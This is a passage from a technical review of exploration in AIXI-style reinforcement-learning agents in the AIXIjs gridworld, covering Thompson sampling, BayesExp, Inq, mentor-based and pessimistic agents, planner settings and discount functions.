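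If the dispenser always gives reward (θ = 1), an agent can rule out a tile completely after one cycle there without reward. In this version of the maze, the MDL agent searched the tiles in order and collected significantly more reward than AIξ with a uniform prior. AIξ gave distant tiles the same weight as nearby ones, so it often went deep into the maze before it had finished searching near the start.

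This success has several explanations besides the MDL agent's method. Aslanides notes that one of the simplest hypotheses happened to be true, so the dispenser was early in the search order. If it had been last, the agent would have checked every other tile first. The agents also had different biases, since the MDL agent favoured tiles near the start and AIξ had no preference. A fairer test would give AIξ a prior with the same preference. Aslanides observes that AIXI, with its simplicity prior, combines the advantages of both agents.

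AIξ also did worse than usual in this maze. Aslanides and colleagues found that it received less reward with θ = 1 than with θ = 0.75, even though a dispenser that always gives a reward should be easier to find. They explain that AIξ rules out hypotheses so quickly that few possible dispenser locations remain within its short planning horizon. The MDL agent has the same weakness in principle. In an open ten-by-ten grid, the start of the next row is ten moves from the end of the current one, too far for a planner that looks six steps ahead.

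### Two rules for dropping a hypothesis

The 2017 conference paper gives a different rule for choosing a hypothesis. Aslanides and colleagues have the agent act on the hypothesis with the lowest score, and the score of a hypothesis $\nu$ after $t$ steps is

$$S(\nu)=K(\nu)+\lambda\left(\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(e_1)}+\cdots+\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(e_t)}\right),$$

where $e_k$ is the percept at step $k$, and the positive constant λ sets how much the evidence counts against the complexity $K(\nu)$. The agent now weighs simplicity against fit, so a hypothesis can lose its place without becoming impossible.

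Each unrewarded cycle on the tile where the current hypothesis places the dispenser adds 2λ bits to that hypothesis's score, because it gives such a cycle probability 0.25 and $-\log_2 0.25 = 2$. Hypotheses that place the dispenser elsewhere assign probability 1 to an unrewarded cycle there, so their scores do not change. If the current hypothesis is $d$ bits simpler than an untested rival, the agent switches to the rival, or to another hypothesis with a lower score, once the number of unrewarded cycles exceeds $d/(2\lambda)$.

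It takes about 6 bits to tell 60 tiles apart. For a difference of 6 bits, the agent would switch after 4 cycles with λ = 1, after 31 cycles with λ = 0.1, and after 301 cycles with λ = 0.01, which is longer than a standard run. With a reasonable λ, the agent would no longer get stuck on its starting tile but would go from tile to tile, revisiting them if necessary. With λ = 1 and a prior of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, it would always act on the most probable hypothesis, which makes it a version of Thompson sampling without the random draw.

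The published experiment did not test this improvement because it used only the deterministic maze, where Aslanides and colleagues note that λ is effectively zero. Every percept there has a probability of either 1, which adds nothing to the score, or 0, which makes the score infinite. Any positive λ therefore gives the same choices as the strict rule in the thesis. Only the thesis reports the failure with θ = 0.75, and neither publication reports a test of whether the new rule would prevent it.

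Aslanides and colleagues also state that the selected hypothesis converges to the true environment if that environment is in the class. This is plausible for $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$ but cannot be true in general, because the agent in the lever example would never see evidence against its hypothesis, whatever the value of λ. The new rule changes how the agent responds to evidence, but the agent would still need the exploration bursts to obtain it.

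### Limit guarantees and short runs

Thompson sampling has a guarantee that AIξ lacks, yet AIξ did better over 200 cycles in the gridworld experiment. The two results are compatible because the theorem puts no bound on how long convergence takes. Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate of convergence is probably impossible for classes this broad. The experiment measures speed in one easy maze, where AIξ can also become optimal because it learns the dispenser's location from a single payout. Nothing in the maze makes AIξ stop exploring too early, so Thompson sampling's guarantee gives it no advantage there.

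A second theorem by Leike and colleagues seems closer to practice. It concerns regret, the total reward an agent misses compared with the best policy. Thompson sampling's regret per step goes to zero if, as time goes on, the agent loses a smaller share of its future reward when recovering from mistakes. The maze does not meet this condition under a constant discount factor of 0.99, because an agent ten moves from the dispenser loses about 10% of its discounted future reward on the way back, whether at step 100 or step 100,000.

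With exact arithmetic, the MDL agent with θ = 0.75 would never leave its starting tile, so the short run accurately shows its behavior in the limit. A longer run would have been more misleading, because a rounding error would have made the agent move on after about 535 cycles, and an observer might have mistaken this for learning.

The maze with a dogmatic prior, where AIξ never leaves its corner, would better test the practical value of Thompson sampling's guarantee. At each draw, Thompson sampling would have a 1% chance of picking a maze without the imagined traps, and it would then leave the corner if a dispenser were within its planning horizon. With a draw every six cycles, the chance of picking such a maze at least once is about 28% in 200 cycles and 81% in 1,000. Aslanides reports no such experiment.

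## Agents that explore on a schedule: BayesExp and Inq

BayesExp and Inq explore deliberately, whereas Thompson sampling explores only as a side effect of acting on hypotheses that may be false. Both agents normally act as AIξ does, but they pursue information gain, the Kullback-Leibler agent's goal, when they expect to learn enough. They differ in how firmly they commit to exploring, which determines the kind of asymptotic optimality each achieves.

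### How BayesExp works

Tor Lattimore proposed BayesExp in 2013. The agent keeps track of two values, the most reward it can expect under its mixture and the most information it can expect to gain. It also has a schedule of thresholds $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\ldots$ that shrinks towards zero. It repeats these steps:

1. It calculates the expected information gain of the best information-seeking policy.
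2. If this gain is above the current threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows that policy for one effective horizon, which leaves out only a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discount weight.
3. Otherwise, it takes AIξ's action for one step.

In the lever example, AIξ gave up on the right lever after seven failures, when the probability that the lever would ever pay had fallen to 1/129. Suppose BayesExp has the same history, pulls the left lever for a while, and uses a threshold of $1/t$ bits. By step 16, the threshold has dropped to 0.063 bits. The right lever pays on every pull once it has started, so a single pull shows whether it has started. The agent gives about a 0.77% probability that it has, so the expected information gain from a pull is about 0.065 bits. This exceeds the threshold, so the agent starts a burst of exploration, whereas AIξ would never pull that lever again.

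With a discount factor of 0.99, this burst lasts 276 steps. If the first pull gives a reward, the agent has nothing more to learn, but the algorithm keeps it seeking information until the burst ends, so it may neglect the better lever it has just found.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports Lattimore's proof that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so its bursts of exploration become rarer. Between bursts, the expected information gain is below a threshold that keeps shrinking, so the agent's predictions are nearly right even for policies it is not following. But the agent can lose reward for a whole horizon during each burst, and bursts may recur forever, so the proof does not extend to strong asymptotic optimality.

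AIXIjs includes BayesExp, but Aslanides's thesis has no separate experiment on it. Aslanides and colleagues give the algorithm in their 2017 paper but don't report running it there either.

### How Inq decides when to explore

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It plans "expeditions" of every length. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for $m$ steps from which the agent expects to learn the most, including what to do after each percept that might occur on the way. At every step, Inq considers starting a new expedition or continuing one that it could have started earlier. It takes the next action of the $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago with probability

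$$\rho(m,k)=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}\right\}.$$

Here $V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information the agent expected to gain from the whole expedition when it began, and the constant $\eta$ sets how inquisitive the agent is. With the remaining probability, Inq takes AIξ's action.

The first term in the formula is a cap that makes long expeditions rare and keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Inq decides at every step whether to continue, so to complete an $m$-step expedition deliberately, it must choose that expedition $m$ times in a row. The table shows the consequences when the expected gain is high enough for the cap to apply.

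| Length $m$ | Maximum probability per step, for each starting time | Maximum for all expeditions of this length | Chance of choosing every step of one expedition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/46,656 |
| 6 | 1/252 | 1/42 | about 1 in 260 trillion |

The agent may still complete a long expedition by chance, because different expeditions often recommend the same action. Cohen and colleagues accept the inefficiency because if an agent had to finish every long expedition, its value would repeatedly drop sharply. BayesExp's bursts cause this problem. At step 16 of the lever example, the one-step expedition has the same expected gain of 0.065 bits. With $\eta$ = 1, that expedition alone gives Inq a 6.5% chance of pulling the right lever, and Inq can return to the left lever immediately afterwards.

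### Why Inq is strongly optimal

The proof begins with the limited amount of information available. If the prior $w$ has entropy $\text{Ent}(w)$ and gives the true environment $\mu$ a weight $w(\mu)$, then for every length $m$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\rho_t(m,0)^{m+1}\right]\le\frac{m\,\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}.$$

Of the $m+1$ factors of $\rho$, $m$ account for the chance of completing the expedition, and one represents the information the agent expects to gain from it. An infinite sum of positive terms is finite only if the terms go to zero, so the probability of starting any given expedition also goes to zero.

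The cap does not change over time, so this probability can shrink only if the expected information gain shrinks. Eventually, the agent can learn almost nothing from even the most informative plan of each length. Its predictions therefore become accurate for every plan, whereas AIXI's may become accurate only for the policy it follows. Rewards far in the future count for little, so accurate predictions over a long enough stretch lead to nearly optimal choices. Inq also makes those choices almost all the time, since its total probability of exploring goes to zero.

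Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 proof that strong optimality is impossible covers only deterministic agents, so it doesn't apply to Inq, which acts randomly. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often even though the probability goes to zero.

The theorem requires a prior with finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues obtain by making AIXI's simplicity prior slightly steeper. It also requires a bounded effective horizon. They suspect that no agent whose horizon grows without limit can be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. No computable agent can be strongly optimal in that class, so the guarantee for it applies only to the ideal Inq.

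The bound adds little constraint in a short run. With 60 equally likely mazes and $\eta$ = 1, it allows the sum for one-step expeditions to reach 354, measured in bits, but the cap of 1/2 already keeps that sum below 50 over 200 cycles.

### The comparison in AIXIjs

Cohen and colleagues added Inq to a fork of AIXIjs and compared it with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. They used mazes of 10×10 and 20×20 tiles, each with one dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. Each agent ran 50 times in each size of maze, with the usual six-step horizon and 600 simulations per decision. They set $\eta$ to 1 after finding that values up to 1 worked well. Each run lasted 200 cycles, according to the notes accompanying the fork.

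In the smaller maze, all three agents performed about equally well. In the larger one, Inq and BayesExp again performed about equally well, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to Thompson sampling's trouble when it samples a dispenser location beyond its planning horizon, which happens more often in a larger maze. Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tiles.

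The experiment shows that inquisitive exploration works in a gridworld, but it does not show any benefit from strong optimality, since the weakly optimal BayesExp performed as well as Inq. Cohen and colleagues remark that good exploration in a gridworld just means visiting new tiles. The agents never need to complete a long and specific sequence of actions, and the theory distinguishes them more clearly in environments where they do. The experiment did not include AIξ, so it also does not show whether either agent's extra exploration earns more reward than AIξ's own.

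### Exploration in a world with traps

None of these mazes contained traps. In the demonstration of the dogmatic prior, AIξ stays in its corner because it is 99% sure that the neighbouring tiles are traps. Stepping onto one would show whether that tile is a trap, with an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. The Kullback-Leibler agent avoids traps when it has something better to learn elsewhere, but in the corner it has no other source of information. BayesExp therefore steps out once its threshold falls below 0.08 bits, whether or not the traps are real.

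The danger extends beyond BayesExp. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, for any strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again finds itself in a recognisable situation where some fixed plan would have at least a fixed chance of causing it.

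The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a machine has a dangerous switch, and the agent only ever presses it five times. A second environment is identical until the sixth press, after which every reward is the maximum forever. This environment is computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too. But the agent never presses the switch a sixth time, so its history is the same in both environments. In the second, it keeps forgoing the maximum reward, and its gap to the best policy never closes. This contradicts its asymptotic optimality, and the same argument applies to any finite number of presses.

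The argument extends from a switch to any computable plan of finite length, provided the situation in which the plan begins keeps recurring. Its one assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum, since an agent with nearly perfect prospects would have nothing better to look for.

If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% over 100 tries and 0.004% over 1,000. Over infinitely many tries, it falls to zero. A similar result holds for a weakly optimal agent, but only for dangers that are available in a share of its time steps that doesn't shrink to zero.

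Asymptotic optimality requires success in every computable environment, however unlikely, so the agent has to try everything in case it leads to an imagined heaven. The dogmatic prior had the opposite effect, because an imagined hell kept the agent from trying anything new. Hutter's co-author Cohen and his colleagues illustrate the problem with a childhood memory. One of them had wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and realised that he could never find out safely. They conclude that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring, which had looked like a defect, seems reasonable.

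### How much the theorem establishes

The second of the theorem's two possible outcomes, in which a danger becomes inaccessible, is not always bad, because someone may have removed the danger. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer reach its own destruction, and they call this incapacitation. They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any event, but the alarming interpretation depends on a judgement about what inaccessibility would involve in practice.

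The theorem also gives no timescale, and it applies only if the agent has to succeed in every computable environment. The argument would not apply if a designer could safely rule out the imagined heavens. $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$ does this in a small way, since none of its mazes starts giving maximum reward after the hundredth visit to a trap. But it is hard to know which possibilities one can rule out in a world one does not fully understand.

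### A mentor that explores for the agent

The same 2020 paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human or an existing program that its designers trust. Mentee acts like AIξ except when it explores, when the mentor chooses the action. The probability that it explores depends on how much it expects to learn about its environment and the mentor's policy, and is calculated with a formula much like Inq's.

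Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The mentor does not have to be good at the task, and Mentee may surpass the mentor. The proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers possible.

The experiments with Mentee used a 10×10 maze in AIXIjs. Each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. Dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents used 1,200 simulations per decision and initially considered each tile equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

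Mentee earned more on average over 20 runs than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues used one random seed for these runs and report similar results with several others.

This clearly demonstrates the danger, but the comparison favours Mentee, because only its mentor knew where the traps were. AIξ would have been a useful control. Over a six-step horizon, an agent loses 180 points in a trap and earns an average of 4.5 from a dispenser. If there is no penalty for waiting, a new tile is worth trying for reward only when its chance of being a trap is below about 2.4%. The agents' initial estimate was 25%, so AIξ would probably have stayed where it was, avoiding the traps without a mentor but earning nothing.

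Mentee's guarantee also has a gap. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if its beliefs about an untried action are wrong. They say it would be better to have a mentor who could veto dangerous actions, if the mentor could recognise them. They doubt that a mentor could do so in complex environments, where a person might never carry out a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger when an agent begins it.

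### Pessimism about untried actions

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger that Mentee does not remove. Its agent selects candidate environments in order of current weight, highest first, until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those environments.

Suppose three candidates have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and $\beta$ is 0.95. The agent keeps the first two. An action that leads to zero reward forever under the second candidate has a worst-case value of zero, even if it earns the maximum under the other two. AIξ would value that action at 0.92.

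Such an agent would rarely explore, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it draws one candidate environment and one candidate mentor policy from its beliefs, and calculates how well that policy would do in that environment. If the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act. It also defers to the mentor when every available action has a worst-case value of zero. As with Mentee, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it comes to ask for help only rarely.

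The safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The proof uses a copy of the true environment in which all rewards are zero once $E$ happens. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of this copy divided by that of the true environment. Until $E$ happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the copy among its top candidates and avoids causing $E$. The dogmatic prior also relies on a threat that the agent cannot refute, but here the threat protects against unprecedented events without the designers having to list them, and the mentor can still try new things.

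The required pessimism can be extreme. If $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are both 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could first watch the mentor act for a long time, which would raise $w(\mu)$, the weight of the true environment. If $w(\mu)$ rose to 0.5, $\beta$ could be 0.999995.

In another example from their paper, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The pessimistic agent learns to favour heads, so an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin. This is an unprecedented event, and it happens with probability 1 whatever the value of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the theorem implies that the mentor almost certainly makes the final choice that triggers it. The guarantee covers only that final choice, so the agent can still bring about a situation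 in which an ordinary action by the mentor has an unprecedented result.

Cohen and Hutter report no experiment with the pessimistic agent, which they say is tractable only with a very simple model class. A model class of 60 mazes with different traps would probably be simple enough to test the agent in AIXIjs.

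## Planning and discounting settings that change behaviour

The agents described so far differ in what they value and how they explore. They all use a planner, which estimates the best action from a few hundred simulations, and a discount function, which sets how much later rewards count. Changing either can make the same agent behave quite differently. AIμ is the best agent for studying this because it already knows its environment, so its mistakes can't come from learning.

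### Why even AIμ falls short

Aslanides ran AIμ and AIξ 50 times each in the standard maze, with AIξ using $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$. AIμ earned far more reward than AIξ. AIξ's results varied widely because the dispenser is in a corner and the agent can easily go deep into the wrong part of the maze. In some runs it found the dispenser early, in some it found it late, and in others it may not have found it at all in 200 cycles.

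AIμ's results varied much less. Most of the variation came from the dispenser, whose irregular payouts alone would make a 200-cycle average differ by about 3 points from run to run. But AIμ's average over the 50 runs stayed below the optimal policy's. Random payouts don't explain this, since they should raise the score about as often as they lower it.

Aslanides blames ρUCT, which does not represent locations and so wastes many simulations on plans that go in circles. From the corner of an open grid, the 15,625 possible six-step action sequences end on only 28 tiles. A planner that recognised tiles could combine the sequences that end on the same one, but ρUCT treats them as separate futures. Only one sequence reaches the tile six moves to the right.

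Part of the shortfall may come from the benchmark. The thesis gives the optimal average reward after $t$ cycles as $75-D/t$, where the dispenser is $D$ moves away and gives a reward three-quarters of the time. This formula counts rewards from the first cycle, before any agent could reach the dispenser. With $D$ = 10 and $t$ = 200, it gives 74.95, while the best possible expected average is about 71. If Aslanides plotted the formula as printed, even a perfect planner would appear to fall short.

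### Simulations, horizon and the exploration constant

When Aslanides gave AIμ more simulations per decision, its reward approached the optimum, which supports his explanation. With very few simulations, it never found the dispenser. He considers 400 simulations a realistic minimum for AIμ. AIξ needs more because each of its simulations first draws a maze from its beliefs and then draws a percept from that maze. The extra draw adds randomness to the averages.

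A longer horizon made little difference by itself. A twelve-step horizon allows about 244 million action sequences, so the same number of simulations covers a much smaller share of them. Short horizons also work well in many mazes. With a uniform prior, AIξ can often manage with a horizon of two steps because it usually has an untested tile next to it, though it may waste time in dead ends.

The constant $C$, which sets how strongly ρUCT favours rarely tried actions, had a larger effect. Aslanides tested it in a chain of states that rewards patience. At every step, AIμ can take a reward of 4 and return to the start of the chain, or move one state along for no reward. After six moves along the chain in a row, it gets a reward of 1,000 and can begin again, so always moving along earns an average of 167 per step.

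AIμ found this policy only if its horizon was at least six steps. With a long enough horizon, the result depended on $C$:

| $C$ | AIμ's behaviour in the chain |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Misses the large reward |
| 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5 | Collects the large reward as often as possible |
| 1, 5 or 10 | Collects the large reward, but not reliably |

A random six-step plan reaches the large reward once in 64 tries, so a purely random search would find it about nine times in 600 simulations. With $C$ = 0.01, the search stops trying alternatives too early and settles on the small reward. With $C$ at 1 or above, it keeps trying everything, so its average for moving along the chain includes many plans that stop short of the large reward, and it underestimates the value of that move.

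Aslanides cites a rule of thumb from Veness and colleagues that low values of $C$ produce deep search trees and far-sighted plans. The result at $C$ = 0.01 goes against this, since a deep tree does not help if the search has committed to the wrong branch. The best value of $C$ also differs between environments. Aslanides used $C$ = 1 for his planning experiments in the maze, but that value was too high in the chain.

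### How the model class affects AIξ's reward

AIξ's reward also depends on its model class, but the two publications disagree about how. In Aslanides's thesis, AIξ earned less with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$ than with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, and its reward varied less between runs. In the later paper by Aslanides and colleagues, it earned more with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$, and its reward varied more towards the end.

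Both publications report that with $\mathcal{M}_{\text{Dirichlet}}$, AIξ may find the dispenser and then leave it. In the thesis, this appears as a temporary bump in average reward between about cycles 20 and 50. The model's tile counts can explain this behaviour. Suppose the agent steps onto the dispenser and gets a reward in one cycle and nothing in the next. The model started with a count of one each for "empty" and "dispenser", so both counts are now two, and the estimated chance of a reward is 1/2. The estimate is also 1/2 for a neighbouring tile that the agent has seen but not visited. The neighbour is the better choice because the agent knows less about it and can return to the dispenser if the new tile doesn't give a reward.

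### The knowledge-seekers that out-earned AIξ

In the thesis, the Square and Shannon knowledge-seeking agents earned significantly more reward than AIξ, and this result remains unexplained. Both agents value improbable percepts, and they stay on the dispenser once they find it. Aslanides wondered whether this might earn them more reward than AIξ by accident, so he compared all three using $\mathcal{M}_{\text{loc}}$, with the same uniform prior and the standard settings.

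This shouldn't happen to a Bayes-optimal agent. By definition, AIξ's policy maximises expected reward under the mixture $\xi$. If someone placed the dispenser at random according to the prior, AIξ would earn at least as much on average as any other agent with the same information, including one that ignores reward.

Aslanides offered two explanations and doubted both. The first was that the planner finds sources of randomness more easily than sources of reward. He tested this by giving AIξ 2,000 simulations per decision, far more than the other agents had, and got a similar result. The second was a bug in the planner that affects only reward-seeking agents. He thought this unlikely because the agents' code differs only in the line that defines their utility. He left the result as an open problem, and in his conclusion he called it "confronting" and asked again whether the cause was a bug.

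The first explanation has more in its favour than Aslanides suggests. Suppose the dispenser could be on any of 60 tiles. When a simulation steps onto an untested tile, the chance of a payout is 0.75/60, or 1 in 80. In the other 79 cases, AIξ gets −1, the same as on a tile known to be empty. The Square agent gets −0.9875 on the untested tile and −1 on the empty one, because it wasn't certain that the untested tile would pay nothing. Nearly every simulation therefore gives the Square agent a small reason to prefer untested tiles, while AIξ has to rely on rare payouts. However, this doesn't easily explain why the Shannon agent also beat AIξ, since the Shannon agent's high utility cap weakens its search.

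Another possible explanation is that the guarantee does not cover this experiment, because it concerns the average over all the mazes in the prior and Aslanides used a single maze. An agent that is worse on average can still do better when the dispenser is in a particular corner. The MDL agent beat AIξ in the deterministic maze partly because the dispenser was early in its search order. The guarantee also applies to the exact AIξ, whereas the agent in the browser estimates its reward over the next six steps and ignores the rest of the run. Extra simulations would not change the maze or the six-step limit. Moving the dispenser to each open tile in turn and averaging the results would show how much of the gap is due to the choice of maze.

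No later work with the software seems to have resolved the question. Aslanides and colleagues do not mention the result in their 2017 paper. The experiments listed in the notes to Catt's fork, *Roger the robot :)*, compare Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last recorded change to Aslanides's own repository was in July 2020.

### The discount factor at which patience pays

In the chain, an agent may take the small reward because its planner misses the large one or because it doesn't value distant rewards enough. The discount function determines how much it values them. Under geometric discounting, a reward $d$ steps away has weight $g^d$, where $g$ is the discount factor.

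The thesis also gives example values for the chain of 5 for the small reward and 100 for the large one, with six steps. The patient policy gets 100 on the sixth step, five steps after the first, and then repeats. The impatient policy gets 5 on every step. Both repeat every six steps, so it is enough to compare one round. Patience is better if

$$100\,g^5>5\,(1+g+g^2+g^3+g^4+g^5).$$

| $g$ | Value of one large reward | Value of six small rewards |
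|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| 0.674 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 16.8 | 14.7 |
| 0.9 | 59.0 | 23.4 |
| 0.99 | 95.1 | 29.3 |

The agent should take the small reward if $g$ is below about 0.67. The thesis is not entirely consistent about the length of the loop, and if the agent needs a seventh step to return to the start after the payoff, the threshold rises to about 0.68.

At the usual discount factor of 0.99, waiting for the larger reward is worth more than three times as much as taking the small one. An agent with this discount factor that takes the small reward must have a planning problem, such as a horizon of five steps. But an observer who sees only its actions can't distinguish it from an agent with a perfect planner and a discount factor of 0.6.

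### Discounting that makes an agent change its plans

Sean Lamont extended AIXIjs to run with any discount function. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) then tested how different discount functions affect AIμ in the chain environment, in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*.

One alternative to geometric discounting is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $d$ steps away the weight

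$$\frac{1}{(1+\kappa d)^{\beta}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how steeply the weight falls, and $\beta$ is at least 1. Some researchers think people discount roughly this way. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, which can reverse an agent's preferences as a reward gets closer.

Suppose an agent with $\kappa$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 1 can choose between 100 points at one step and 150 points at the next. Ten steps before the first reward, the two options are worth 9.1 and 12.5, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the first reward is available immediately, they are worth 100 and 75, and the agent takes the smaller one. This is time inconsistency, in which an agent abandons its earlier plan without learning anything new. It can't happen with geometric discounting, because each extra step of delay multiplies the weight by the same constant.

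Lattimore and Hutter, in *Time consistent discounting*, show more generally which discount functions have this problem, and warn that it can lead to very poor behaviour. Write $\gamma^k_t$ for the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. The discounting is time-consistent if, for every $k$, there is a positive number $a_k$ such that

$$\gamma^k_t=a_k\,\gamma^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

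The agent may scale all its weights up or down as it ages, but it must never change how it weighs one future date against another.

Lamont and colleagues used rewards of 4 and 1,000 in the chain and ran each simulation for 200 steps. At every step, they read AIμ's plan from the search tree and checked whether its next action matched. They compared only one step ahead because plans near the horizon are often unreliable. For geometric and hyperbolic discounting, they used a horizon of ten steps, 10,000 simulations per decision and $C$ = 0.01. Aslanides had found that value of $C$ too low, but AIμ could collect the large reward with the longer horizon and many more simulations.

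| Discounting | Setting | AIμ's behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $g$ from 0.1 to 0.4 | Always takes the small reward | 792 |
| Geometric | $g$ = 0.5 | Switches erratically between policies | Not given |
| Geometric | $g$ from 0.6 to 1 | Always moves along the chain | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | $\kappa$ below 1.8 | Always moves along the chain | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | $\kappa$ = 1.8 | Takes the small reward but plans to start along the chain at the next step | 792 |
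| Hyperbolic | $\kappa$ above 1.8 | Always takes the small reward | 792 |
| Power | $\beta$ = 1.01 | Takes the small reward at first and later moves along the chain | 15,412 |

The hyperbolic rows follow the shorter conference version by Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), also titled *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*. The full paper reverses the directions, with patience when $\kappa$ is above 1.8 and impatience when it is below. The conference version is probably right, because a larger $\kappa$ makes distant rewards count for less.

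Lamont and colleagues found no inconsistent actions under geometric discounting, as the theory predicts. They attribute the erratic behaviour at $g$ = 0.5 to the two policies having nearly equal values. But with these rewards, the values are equal at about $g$ = 0.36, if the large reward comes on the sixth step, as in their definition of the chain. At 0.5, waiting for the large reward is worth about 32 and taking the small rewards about 8. At 0.4, the agent always took the small rewards, although waiting was still worth more (about 10, against about 7). The planner, or some detail of the code, must therefore have made the agent less patient than its discount function implies. The conference version leaves out the geometric results because they "provide little insight", but they help separate the planner's effect from the discount function's.

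### The plan that AIμ never carries out

At $\kappa$ = 1.8, AIμ planned at every step to take the small reward once and then make six moves along the chain to the large one. At the next step, it took the small reward again and postponed the rest of the plan. It did this 200 times in a row, so it earned as little as an agent that never planned to wait. Lamont and colleagues describe the agent as "eternally procrastinating" and see the result as support for using hyperbolic discounting to model some irrational human behaviour.

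The arithmetic behind this kind of procrastination is easier to follow with a large reward of 200. With $\kappa$ = 1.8 and $\beta$ = 1, AIμ could compare three plans, ignoring small rewards after the payoff:

| When the agent starts along the chain | Small rewards first | Large reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| After one step | 4.0 | 16.9 | 20.9 |
| After two steps | 5.4 | 14.7 | 20.1 |

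The agent's best plan is to start after one step. An immediate 4 points is worth one delay, but 4 points one step away count for only 1.4, so the agent doesn't plan to delay twice. Hyperbolic weights depend only on how far away a reward is, so the agent faces the same choice one step later. It therefore always plans to start at the next step and never starts.

With the actual reward of 1,000, however, the formula doesn't predict procrastination. At $\kappa$ = 1.8, starting now is worth 100, while waiting one step is worth 4 + 84.7, or about 89. With $\beta$ = 1, starting immediately is best for every $\kappa$ that Lamont and colleagues tried, up to 3.0. Hyperbolic discounting is time-inconsistent, but the discount function alone does not explain why the inconsistency appeared at $\kappa$ = 1.8.

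A possible cause is that ρUCT averages over all its simulations, including those that leave the chain before the payoff. If this made the large reward look five times smaller, the agent would form exactly the plan that Lamont and colleagues observed. They didn't test how the result depends on the number of simulations, but they warn that reproducing it with later versions of the software may require different planner settings. They found procrastination at only one of the eleven values of $\kappa$ they tested, so it may occur only in a narrow range.

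### An agent that becomes patient with age

Lamont and colleagues also tested power discounting, in which a reward at step $t$ of the agent's life has weight $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. With $\beta$ = 1.01, an agent at step 1 values a reward five steps later at about 16% of an immediate one. At step 100, the figure is about 95%. The agent's effective horizon therefore grows with age, but its discounting is still time-consistent because the relative weight of any two steps never changes.

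AIμ took the small reward for about the first 100 steps. It then began to alternate between collecting the large reward and taking the small one for a few steps. It spent fewer steps on the small reward each time, until it always moved along the chain. Its total of 15,412 points corresponds to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. Lamont and colleagues found no inconsistent actions and attribute the change to the growing horizon.

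The growing horizon can't be the whole explanation, because an agent with a good planner would have been patient from the start. At step 1, the large reward is already worth about 164 to the agent, while six small rewards are worth about 10 in total.

The exploration constant may explain the delay. As the agent ages, the weights of all its rewards shrink, while the bonus for rarely tried actions stays the same size. Lamont and colleagues knew that a large bonus would eventually dominate the search, so they lowered $C$ to 0.001. They also raised the number of simulations to 100,000 and cut the horizon to seven steps. By step 100, each reward has about a hundredth of the weight it would have had at step 1, so a $C$ of 0.001 has the same effect as 0.1 without discounting. In Aslanides's experiment, AIμ missed the large reward at 0.01 and collected it reliably at 0.1. The agent may therefore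 have become patient partly because its search had started to explore enough.

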